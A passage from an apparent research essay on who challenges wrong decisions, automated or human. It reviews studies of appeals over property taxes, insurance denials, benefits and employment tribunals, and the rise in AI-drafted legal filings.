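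Holz and colleagues gave some of the other owners a step-by-step guide and a completed form. This raised the share who appealed by 29 percentage points among minority owners and 34 among the rest. By the following March, however, only the non-minority owners who received help had won more appeals than the control group. This result covers the 983 people in the first year of the experiment. The county had settled only about a third of their appeals by then, so later decisions could change the result.

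Weak evidence does not seem to explain why minority owners gained so little, since both groups chose in much the same way from a list of comparable homes to support their case. In a separate experiment, the researchers emailed county assessors in several states to ask for help with an appeal, and assessors replied less often when the sender's name suggested a minority homeowner. These assessors did not decide the Indianapolis appeals, but the finding makes unequal treatment there more plausible.

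The researchers also tested whether people held back because they expected discrimination. They offered some owners a one-in-four chance of a guaranteed $75 for filing, with the researchers paying the difference if the county cut the tax bill by less. Filing rose by a further 14 points among minority owners and did not change among the rest. Holz and colleagues reason that the money appealed to people who expected nothing from the county. They found no similar difference when they divided owners by home value, education, knowledge of appeals or attitude to risk. But they also found that minority owners had been more optimistic than others about their chances of winning and how much they would save, which fits poorly with this explanation.

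In the control group, 8.4% of men and 4.8% of women filed an appeal. Women seem to have filed less often because they underestimated what an appeal was worth. Telling owners how often appeals succeeded and how much they saved raised filing among women by about 11 percentage points and had no clear effect on men.

### Asking for a better grade

In *Ask and You Shall Receive?*, Li and Zafar (2023) found that men at a large public university were 18.6% more likely than women to have a grade changed in their favour, even though any student could ask an instructor for a change with little more than an email or a visit.

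That figure depends on both how often students ask and how often they succeed, so they surveyed students and instructors about the requests themselves. Requests were common, and men made more of them. In an experiment with money at stake, men were also willing to pay more for the chance to ask. Differences in beliefs and in the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extroversion and agreeableness, accounted for almost a third of the gender difference, and the rest is unexplained. A changed grade also does not prove that the original was wrong, because some instructors may give in to students who persist.

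Personality also seems to affect who contacts the billing office about a medical bill. *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) surveyed a national sample of Americans, of whom 203 had recently received a bill that they disputed or could not afford. About 62% of the 203, or someone on their behalf, had contacted the billing office. Extroverted people were more likely to make contact and agreeable people less so.

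The survey also suggests that people without a high school diploma are less likely to contact the office. Their estimated chance of doing so was 20%, compared with over 60% for everyone else. But only seven respondents without a diploma had received such a bill, so the true difference could be far smaller.

Among people who did nothing, 86% thought contacting the office would not change the bill, and only 4% did not know how to contact it. Of 37 people who complained about what they believed was a mistake and had received an answer, 25 got the bill corrected, so those who did nothing may have been too pessimistic. But people with an obvious mistake are probably more likely to call, so those who stayed silent might not have done as well.

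### Insurance denials by income and race

In health insurance, the groups who contest less also face more denials. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) covers 1.5 million privately insured patients. Insurers denied 2.11% of preventive claims for households with incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% for those with $100,000 or more. Some of that difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the service, the area and the insurer.

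In a later study, the same three researchers followed 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports that challenges were less common for patients with household incomes below $50,000, and less likely to succeed. Education made no difference to how common challenges were or how likely they were to succeed.

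The income gap in success rates is modest. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) gives rates of roughly 48% for low-income households and 52% for those earning over $100,000. These are probably shares of contested claims, not of all denied claims as the article states, because Hoagland and colleagues found that doctors resubmitted only about a third of denied preventive claims.

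The pattern for race was different. Patients from minority groups were generally less likely to contest a denial but more likely to win when they did. The researchers suggest that some of these patients may have contested only denials that were clearly wrong. We would expect this if filing is harder for one group, because only people with strong cases would think it worth the trouble. In Cook County, however, Black owners filed less and also won less. Difficulty in filing cannot explain both results by itself, so either their appeals were weaker or officials treated them differently.

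Black and Hispanic patients won more often, but on average a successful challenge reduced their share of the bill by less than it did for white patients.

Insurance data often do not show whether the patient or the doctor's office started the challenge, another limitation that Horný and Hoagland (2026) acknowledge in *Health Insurance Claim Denials*. A gap between rich and poor patients could therefore come from differences between their clinics. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that denials hit safety-net providers, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, hardest. It also cites an estimate that appealing costs about half as much as the revenue at stake. A clinic with few billing staff may leave many denials unchallenged, even when its patients would have won.

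The Commonwealth Fund survey *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports that nearly nine in ten people who remembered a denial blamed the insurer, but only about half appealed. For people who notice an insurance denial, then, failing to blame someone is rarely what prevents an appeal.

Among people who do appeal, those with the greatest need may be the least likely to win. Yaver (2024), in *Rationing by Inconvenience*, found that people in poorer health were less likely to win their appeals, as were Black patients on Medicaid. She argues that many denials went unappealed because of administrative burdens, including the effort of learning how to appeal and the psychological strain.

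### Students and prisoners

Research in American schools only partly supports the idea that people with less power put up with more. In *Legal Mobilization in Schools* (2010), the sociologist Calvin Morrill and colleagues surveyed 5,461 high school students about discrimination, harassment, restrictions on speech and unfair discipline. Slightly more than half said someone had violated their rights.

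Black and Latino students were more likely than white and Asian American students to report a violation. They were also more likely to say they would take formal legal action in an imagined case. But among students who had experienced a violation, Black and Latino students were no more likely than white students to have taken such action, and Asian American students were less likely. All groups more often responded outside any legal procedure.

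Black and Latino students had named harms despite their disadvantage. If they do suffer more violations, taking formal action at the same rate as other students would still leave them with more unresolved violations. The survey is another reason to distrust what people say they would do. In Indianapolis, 36% of the control group said they would like to appeal, but 7% did.

California's prisons are a stronger counterexample. For *Inside the Pyramid of Disputes* (2013), Kitty Calavita and Valerie Jenness interviewed 120 randomly selected men in three prisons. Most had filed a grievance at some point, even though prisoners have very little power over the officials who decide their complaints. Earlier research on disputes would suggest that stigma and self-blame keep prisoners quiet.

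Calavita and Jenness argue that the visibility of law in prison outweighs the usual reasons for silence. Written rules govern food, property, visits and medical care, so a prisoner can often point to the rule that staff have broken. Everyone knows the grievance form exists. Federal law also generally requires prisoners to use the internal procedure before they can sue, which makes filing worthwhile even for someone who expects to lose. Prisoners also can't respond to bad treatment by leaving, which Hirschman called exit.

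Few of these conditions apply to a job applicant rejected by software. The prison study is also limited as evidence about catch rates, because it shows that many prisoners filed at least once but not what share of their justified complaints they pursued.

### Help from people who know the system

Some people who would never appeal alone do so with help. Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied such help in villages near Chennai, India, and in two cities in the Boston area. In both places, officials made decisions about land and housing without algorithms. The researchers wanted to understand how people contest such decisions before governments automate more of them.

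In the Indian villages, members of the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal group, were applying for land title deeds. Applying could mean losing a day's pay to travel to a government office, and officials could later say they had never received the application. Several women said they could not speak to officials with the confidence of educated people. Coordinators from a local charity, who were Irula themselves, prepared applications, followed up on them and went with applicants to meetings. When officials might ignore a request from one family, several families signed a letter together.

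The coordinators also went door to door and recorded which families lacked deeds or documents, so they could find people who needed help without waiting for them to ask. In the Boston area, lawyers generally became involved only after someone contacted them, and people who have not recognised a mistake are unlikely to contact a lawyer about it.

The housing authority had refused priority to one woman in the American study, an immigrant from El Salvador. She did not want to appeal because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to "stir up trouble". Her case manager explained the options and guided her through an appeal, which she won. She still did not understand why the authority had refused her, and she said she would not appeal again.

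The researchers recruited many participants through the charity, case managers and lawyers, so the study offers little evidence about people without such contacts. But it shows how much of an "individual" appeal can be somebody else's work. In the appeal records, this woman would look like someone who had noticed an error and challenged it.

A good case manager has the advantage of having seen many similar cases, and the organisation on the other side usually has it too. The legal scholar Marc Galanter analysed this advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely use a legal system, from "repeat players", such as insurers and large landlords, who use it all the time. A repeat player knows the procedure, has specialists ready and gets to know the officials. It can also accept losing a case, because it cares about its results across all its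 cases.

A repeat player can settle the cases it would probably lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth accuse the insurer of doing something similar. A patient who wants treatment has good reason to accept payment, even though a ruling might have helped thousands of others.

Galanter offered his argument as speculation about how legal systems work. Individuals can still win if he is right, as they do in most appeals over Medicare Advantage denials. But his argument suggests that an organisation can lose many appeals without changing the practice that caused them. Galanter thought that one-shotters would do better if they organised into groups that could act as repeat players, as the Irula families did on a small scale.

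### How unequal complaints can distort a system

When some groups appeal more often than others, results can be unequal even if the original decisions and the reviewers are equally good for everyone. In a hypothetical example, software wrongly denies 1,000 people in each of two groups of the same size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of those people who appeal | 20% | 5% |
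| Appeals | 200 | 50 |
| Corrections, at a 70% success rate | 140 | 35 |
| Wrong denials left standing | 860 | 965 |

Review has helped both groups, but group B now has 12% more uncorrected errors than group A. The fourfold difference in appeals is much larger than the one in Cook County. If the relative gap were the same as the county's, group B would get about 129 corrections instead of 35.

The inequality grows if the company retrains its model on past cases, marking a denial as wrong if an appeal succeeded and as right otherwise. The training data will then mark 140 denials in group A and 35 in group B as wrong, and the other 965 wrong denials in group B as right. Even without data on group membership, if the groups differ in their addresses, jobs or medical histories, the model can learn to approve more people who resemble the successful appellants, most of whom come from group A. Group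 A would then have an advantage in the software's decisions as well as in appeals.

Engineers who fix problems by hand can make the same mistake. Suppose one flaw caused all the errors in group A and a different flaw caused those in group B. If the engineers start with the flaw that led to the most successful appeals, they will repair group A's first. Group B's flaw would have to harm 4,000 people to lead to as many corrections as group A's did after harming 1,000.

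In principle, the company could give complaints from group B more weight, since each correction in that group represents about 29 wrong denials, compared with about seven in group A. But the company would have to know how many wrong denials each group had suffered, and it cannot learn this from appeals alone. The few people in group B who appeal may also have different problems from those who do not.

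If the same flaw caused the errors in both groups, group A's appeals could lead to a fix that helped everyone. Group B's 50 appeals would also be enough to reveal a separate flaw, provided someone read them instead of only counting them.

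## Experiments on notices, explanations and help

The Salvadoran woman in the Boston study won her housing appeal after a case manager guided her through it. We can't tell from her case how much the guidance mattered, because people with case managers differ in many ways from people without them. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they choose at random who gets help. They have tested clearer notices, explanations, different forms of appeal and personal assistance this way.

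Many of these experiments measured opinions, such as whether a decision seemed fair or which procedure people would choose. Fewer recorded whether anyone filed anything. This matters because, in Indianapolis, about five times as many homeowners said they would like to appeal as actually did. More appeals also do not necessarily mean more justified appeals, which are the ones that correct errors.

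### Blaming a person or a program

If people blame software less than they would blame a person for the same harm, automation will reduce complaints even among people who know they were wronged. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In one, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others that an algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and this seemed to account for the whole difference.

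The researchers first recruited 240 people, found no significant difference, and then recruited more. Adding participants after such a result makes a false positive more likely, but the difference in the full sample remained significant after a correction for this. They also found the effect in five further studies, some about race or age. It was weakest in the largest of these, in which about 1,500 people in the UK read about discrimination against women. In that study, the effect was clear among men but uncertain among women, the group the algorithm had harmed.

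A complaint would go to the company, which participants judged less leniently. In another study, 458 people rated their outrage at the company's hiring practices before and after learning of the discrimination.

| Who screened the applications | Outrage before | Outrage after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 |
| HR specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 |

The discrimination raised outrage by less when an algorithm was responsible. But participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and the groups' final levels of outrage did not differ significantly. When Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 technology workers in Norway, the algorithm caused less outrage, but how much people wanted the company to apologise, audit itself and hire more women did not differ significantly.

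In the last study, 225 men rated whether the company was legally liable, averaging 49 out of 100 for the algorithm and 67 for the HR specialist. However, the questions were about intentional discrimination, and people can reasonably doubt that a program intends anything. Discrimination can also be unlawful without intent, as Mary Louis's lawyers argued about SafeRent's scores.

Other experiments give less reason to think that automation shields an organisation. For *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. However, they held a public body less responsible when the algorithm came from outside than when the body had developed it. That is a concern because many organisations buy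 their software, as the landlords who used SafeRent did.

In RAND's experiment, Americans judged algorithms more harshly than humans for the same decisions about jobs and unemployment. They thought algorithms made more errors and were less transparent, but not consistently more biased. This is compatible with Bigman and colleagues' findings, since people may be less angry at a program because it has no motives, but still suspect it of making mistakes. That suspicion could encourage appeals. In Lima and colleagues' *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people who thought a harm was unfair or serious blamed the AI's designers and users more, but hardly changed their view of the AI itself.

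So automation may weaken blame a little, but this is unlikely to be the main reason people do not appeal. Suppose that, in the invented example at the start, automation cut the share of people who blame someone by a sixth, about as much as it cut outrage in the study of 770 people. The catch rate would then fall from 3.8% to 3.2%.

A bigger problem is that the researchers told participants that something had gone wrong, as in RAND's survey. In several of Bigman and colleagues' studies, the story even said an external audit had traced the lack of women to the ratings. Participants were also mostly onlookers, and a woman who had lost a job might react differently.

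### Wanting a right to appeal

Job seekers like having a right to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. Each person made eight such choices. The researchers randomly varied six features of the systems, including how many qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected.

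| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
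| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued re-review about the same at every error rate, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points across the range. If people want appeals in order to correct mistakes, they should value them more when a system makes more mistakes, because a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal at a 30% error rate as at 10%.

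Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value an appeal partly because offering one is a way of treating them with respect. Participants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that erred so often, or assumed that a system offering one was more accurate than its stated error rate implied. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In any of these cases, the popularity of a right to appeal is a poor guide to how many errors it would catch. The audit was the least popular feature, although it could reveal a pattern that no single applicant can see.

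The experiment also did not measure willingness to appeal, because nobody had been rejected and re-review was just a line in a list, with no form to fill in and no wait for an answer.

Preferences are more useful for deciding what a review should look like once someone has asked for it. In *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), people chose between different reviews of an algorithmic decision, and preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. According to Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type of review and its speed than about who carried it out. Participation and speed conflict in practice, because a reviewer who listens to each applicant will take longer. A company that handles thousands of appeals might have to choose between letting people explain themselves and answering them before the apartment or job is gone.

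### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an appeal process makes automated decisions seem fairer. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than they seemed with no appeal, and none made people feel more in control.

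Vaccaro and colleagues found that people's written appeals objected to much more than the decision. Some people questioned the aim of moderating content, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. An ordinary appeal can deal with a post that did not break a rule, but not with an objection to the rule. Louis had a similar difficulty because the procedure could correct her data but not the way SafeRent scored it. Such appeals might help someone looking for systematic errors, even if the person reviewing an individual post had to ignore most of their content.

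Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more favourable result. Their 267 participants read about a fictional application for a loan, for either a home or a holiday. The researchers varied whether the description included an explanation of the decision, human oversight and a right to contest. Explanations made people think better of the information they received, and the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight and the size of the stakes had no detectable effect.

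The measured effect of the right to contest may come partly from the questions used. Measures of procedural fairness usually include whether a decision can be corrected, and participants who have just read about a right to appeal will naturally say that it can. They could still feel that they had little voice or influence over the outcome.

The finding on human oversight seems to contradict the job seekers' strong preference for human involvement. Wang and colleagues think the results could differ because the human made the decision in the hiring experiment but checked an algorithm's work in the loan experiment. They think it could also matter that their participants had to choose between two systems instead of rating one.

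The option to appeal may also do little to make people accept automation. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in the UK whether civil servants or a faster but less accurate AI program should decide claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. Some participants learned that anyone who thought a rejection was unfair could ask a human for redress. They believed this, but the information had no significant effect on their willingness to let the AI decide.

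In the same study, current claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide. People who were not claiming overestimated the claimants' willingness by about four points out of 100, even though the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. This is a reason for caution about relying on onlookers' judgements. The gap is small, but the program was imaginary, and the gap could be larger among people who have just lost their income.

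Perceived fairness is a questionable target for catching errors, whichever of these results is right. Suppose a lender turns someone down by mistake and sends her a clear explanation, as some laws require. She might spot the mistake and challenge it, or conclude the lender had considered her case carefully and give up. She could easily rate the lender as fairer in the second case. Explanations do not always reassure people, though. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations made people happier with the information but also led them to question the procedure. None of these studies counted how many people with a wrong decision went on to challenge it.

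### Letters and assistance

Experiments on public benefits record what people did when their own money was at stake. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, studied the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American payment to low-income workers. Their sample was 35,050 people in California who had filed a tax return and seemed to qualify for the credit, but had not claimed it even after a reminder. They were missing out on an average of about $740 each.

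Sending much the same notice again led 14% to claim. A shorter and clearer notice raised this to 23%, and showing people how much they might receive raised it further. Messages meant to reduce stigma or the fear of an audit did not help. In the terms of administrative burden research, lowering learning costs worked better than trying to lower psychological costs. However, a sentence in a letter may reduce shame or fear too little to show how much they matter.

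In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) compared the effects of information and practical help on 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but were not enrolled. After nine months, 6% of those who got nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter saying that they probably qualified and 18% of those who received the letter with an offer of help in applying.

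The state had to approve each application, so the additional people who enrolled were ones it judged eligible. But those who responded to the letters had higher incomes and were in better health than people who enrolled without one. To get help, people still had to open a letter and ring a number, which may be hardest for those in most need. The Irula coordinators near Chennai, who went from door to door, would probably have reached a different group. Even with help on offer, 82% of the third group had not enrolled after nine months.

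If help with an appeal tripled the share of people who claim, as the letter and assistance tripled enrolment, the catch rate in the invented example would rise from 3.8% to 11.3%. That is a much larger change than the effect of people blaming software less. Almost nine in ten errors would still go uncaught, because the help would come too late for people who never thought the decision was wrong.

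### Lawyers for people who have already appealed

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) tested help at the last step. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a clinic run by law students, received more requests from people in disputes over unemployment benefits than it could take on. In 207 cases, chance determined who received an offer of representation. About 76% of people with an offer won, compared with 72% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision, which is a hardship for someone without wages.

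Representation may still be useful despite this result. The experiment had only 207 cases, so the offer could have raised the success rate by as much as 16 percentage points or lowered it by as much as eight. Many of the people without an offer found a representative elsewhere, so both groups included represented people. In these hearings the judge questions the parties, which makes a lawyer less necessary than in an ordinary court.

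More importantly, everyone in the experiment was already involved in an appeal and had looked for a lawyer, so the experiment excluded people who accept a refusal without appealing. There was also limited room for improvement, because people who received no offer won 72% of their cases. A legal clinic that wanted to correct more errors might do better to find people who had not appealed than to provide better arguments for those who had, at least where unrepresented people already win most of the time.

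The Indianapolis property tax experiment by Holz and colleagues is the field experiment closest to the problem of wrong automated decisions, because its participants were challenging an official figure.

| What people did | Comparison group | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a tax credit | 14% (standard notice again) | 23% (simpler notice) |
| Enrolled for food assistance | 6% (no letter) | 11% (letter), 18% (letter and offer of help) |
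| Filed a property tax appeal | about 7% (told of the right to appeal) | 35–41% (guide and completed form) |
| Won an unemployment benefit case | 72% (no offer) | 76% (offer of representation) |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the interventions. They suggest that doing the work for people can bring in many more appeals than telling them they have a right to appeal. But the Indianapolis participants had agreed to take a survey about property taxes, so they may have been more interested in the subject than the average homeowner. The extra appeals had also not yet produced more successes for minority owners.

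### Applying for a benefit and challenging a refusal

The letters about benefits probably had a larger effect than notices of appeal rights would have. The letters told people that they probably qualified for money, whereas a refusal tells them the opposite. Even a very clear notice comes with a decision that the organisation apparently believes is right, and the reader has to disagree with that decision before the appeal form is of any use. Unlike an application for food assistance, an appeal also accuses someone of a mistake, sometimes an office or employer whose goodwill the person still needs.

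An organisation could copy those letters more closely by telling selected people, "Our decision about you may be wrong." It would first need to know which decisions were doubtful. Bhargava and Manoli could write to people who seemed to qualify because the tax authority had their returns. An insurer that could identify its doubtful denials in the same way could review them without waiting for patients to appeal.

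Without that knowledge, the organisation has to encourage everyone to appeal, including people who were correctly denied. Suppose 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and a simpler notice raises everyone's appeal rate by nine percentage points, the same increase as in the tax credit experiment. That would add nine justified appeals and 81 unjustified ones. This may be worthwhile where reviews cost little and the harm is serious. But if the extra appeals make reviewers rush, they could correct a smaller share of the errors that reach them. Notices that help people recognise particular mistakes, for instance by listing the facts behind a decision, might do better, though only for errors that the person can see.

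Testing this would require combining the experiments with the method of the hospital studies. An insurer could randomly assign different notices to its denials, and independent doctors could read a sample from each group without knowing who had appealed. The insurer would then compare the share of wrong denials that people challenged under each notice. If 10% of denials were wrong, the doctors would have to read about 11,000 files to reliably detect a rise in that share from 4% to 8%. They would have to read about 500 to detect an effect as large as the one in Indianapolis.

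## What happens when complaining becomes cheaper or dearer

Researchers can send a clearer letter to a few thousand people, but they can rarely change the cost of complaining for a whole country. The British government raised that cost in July 2013, when it began charging workers to bring claims against their employers. It had to drop the fees four years later. Since late 2022, chatbots have lowered the cost by drafting complaints for little or nothing. Neither change had a randomly chosen comparison group, but both affected far more people than any experiment.

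### Four years of tribunal fees

Employment tribunals in Great Britain decide disputes over issues such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. They were free to use until the government introduced fees of £390 for simpler claims and £1,200 for most others, partly to discourage weak claims. People with little money could apply for a reduction. The trade union Unison sued, and in July 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they denied people access to justice.

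The court put the lasting fall in claims at 66–70%. Fees may not explain all of it, because from spring 2014 workers also had to contact the conciliation service Acas before they could claim, and Acas settled some disputes. But claims had already collapsed within months of the first fees, before that rule existed.

The court noted that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees came in. If the fees had deterred mainly weak claims, that share should have risen sharply. Suppose that 100 workers used to claim and 40 of them won, and that the fees then deterred 70 of the 100. If only one in five of those 70 would have won, the fees would have removed 14 winners and left 26 among the 30 who still claimed, raising the success rate from 40% to 87%.

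This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fees kept out mainly weak claims, but it doesn't prove that the missing claims were as strong as the rest. Success rates depend on which disputes people settle, as in Priest and Klein's model of lawsuits, and Acas may have settled some of the strongest cases before they became claims.

A simple calculation suggests why they didn't. An employer who lost would normally have to repay the fee, so on money alone a claim was worth bringing if:

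p > F / (V + F)

A worker who faced a £390 fee needed at least a 44% chance of winning and collecting the money to justify claiming £500, but only a 7% chance to justify claiming £5,000. A government study in 2013 had found that only about half of successful claimants received their full award. If we count only full payment, a worker with an 80% chance of winning £500 had about a 40% chance of collecting it and would sensibly have given up, while one with a 20% chance of winning £5,000 had about a 10% chance of collecting it and would sensibly have claimed.

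So a fee deters people with small claims more than people with weak ones. Automated decisions often involve small sums, like the medical claims that Cigna rejected in bulk, and even a modest charge for review could deter most justified appeals.

Within two years of the ruling, individual claims had more than doubled but were still below their old level. By October to December 2025, they were at their highest level since 2012/13, the last full year before fees, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The slow recovery might mean that people took years to learn that claiming was free again. Acas may also have been resolving disputes that would once have become claims. By 2025, the effect of either was hard to separate from that of chatbots.

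### Surges that officials blame on AI

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI use straining a public service by making requests more numerous or more complex. The study covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including benefits, courts, tax and freedom of information. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Other models searched for evidence on each one and recommended whether to keep it, and a human reviewer made the final choice.

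A case was included only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to make, there was some evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty candidate cases met all three conditions.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many bodies to have independently made the same mistake. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere have read the same news about chatbots, so their opinions are not independent. The selection rule also excluded any service where nobody blamed AI, however fast its caseload was growing. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't establish what AI caused or how common such surges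 are.

The kind of surge also matters for catching errors, because a longer appeal does not bring a second wrong decision to anyone's attention. The number of requests had grown in 50 cases. In the other 34, the requests had only become more complex, which often meant longer. A German social court, for example, might now receive a submission of more than 4,000 pages.

Several courts and tribunals report large increases. The British figures below come from Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* and JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). The Australian figures come from a speech quoted in Tomlinson and Meers' *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (2026), and the German figure comes from Schmitz and colleagues.

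| Institution | Change in cases | Who links it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employment tribunals, Great Britain | Individual claims up 39% in 2025/26 | Tribunal presidents, mainly for complexity |
| County courts, England and Wales | Claims up 30% from late 2022 to late 2025 | JUSTICE, as a correlation only |
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | From just over 30,000 a year to an expected 50,000–55,000 | Its president, as the main cause |
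| Some social courts, Germany | Up 55% in 2025 | The courts, for most of the rise |

The headline about employment tribunals overstates what the judges said in the minutes it draws on. They thought AI was "likely behind" more complex claims, inflated demands for compensation and a jump in requests for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker's wages coming. There used to be about 20 such requests a year, and most tribunal offices now receive about that many each month. In the quoted minutes, the judges did not say that AI caused the 39% rise in individual claims. Claims brought by groups of workers fell by 40% in the same year, according to Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics*, so the rise in individual claims does not mean that workers in general claimed more.

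Appeals to other tribunals moved in different directions. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for April to June 2026 records 55% more social security appeals than a year earlier but 21% fewer immigration and asylum appeals. Chatbots can draft both kinds, so something else must also be affecting the numbers. An obvious candidate is the number of refusals, and without that figure nobody can tell whether a larger share of refused people are appealing.

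Even judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, has become busier. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports 2,630 applications in England and Wales in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 44% higher. The judge in charge of the Administrative Court told a meeting in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as a theory to test. They would have expected AI to have a greater effect on everyday complaint systems, which cost little or nothing to use. They also note that caseloads were closer to today's in the mid-2010s, before chatbots could have been responsible.

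### Better evidence from American courts

Shah and Levy (2026) found in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that people representing themselves were involved in about 11% of civil cases in American federal courts (excluding those brought by prisoners) for nearly two decades, and in 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The growth was in types of case where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, with almost none in fields like patents. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so many of the extra claimants would probably not have sued otherwise.

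Shah and Levy found that the growth in people going to court without a lawyer came almost entirely from people who were suing. The number defending themselves without a lawyer fell slightly. This counts against the first objection in Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which is that household debt was growing at the same time, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. Its second argument fits the data better. In 2025 federal agencies cut back their own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

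Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to address other explanations for the rise in self-representation by using prisoners, few of whom can use a chatbot, as a comparison group. By 2025 self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or by 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison is limited because most prisoners already represented themselves, so their rate had little room to rise whatever the cause. Prisoners are also less exposed to changes in the economy or in consumer protection.

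*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looked for AI use in the text of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, scoring each for three signs of machine writing: even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. After ChatGPT's release, the share with a high score rose by about ten percentage points. But filings by self-represented plaintiffs grew by 55%, so about a third of the later ones were additional. Either many people used chatbots in ways that these signs don't reveal, perhaps for advice or for help with a standard form, or AI was only part of the reason for the growth.

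Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that forwards them to the company involved, grew even faster. By the bureau's count, they rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024, and most were about credit reports. Credit-repair firms, which send disputes in bulk for paying customers, may account for much of the increase.

### Whether the added claims succeed

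Most of the new claims in American courts fail, but most claims by people without lawyers always have. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of these cases. Georgetown Law interprets the same data more hopefully, as evidence that self-represented people now lose a little less often and settle a little more often. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said that they still very rarely win.

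Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked machine-written with others filed without a lawyer in the same period. Those that looked machine-written cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the apparently machine-written ones and 8.4% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, because only 47 of the apparently machine-written cases reached a clear judgment. The comparison covers only finished cases, and weak cases tend to finish early. Some people with AI-written complaints would also have sued anyway, and the comparison does not separate their claims from those that would not otherwise have been filed.

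A chatbot may help more when the reader is a company deciding whether to refund someone. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector over more than 820,000 complaints to the consumer bureau and found that those with signs of AI writing were more likely to win relief. The writing may not be the only reason, since people who use chatbots may have other advantages.

It is too early to say for judicial review, because most applications from the last quarter of 2025, when filings rose by 56%, had not yet reached the stage at which a judge decides whether they may proceed. Local Government Lawyer (2026) reports that 170 had reached it, and that judges had found 21 of those, about one in eight, totally without merit.

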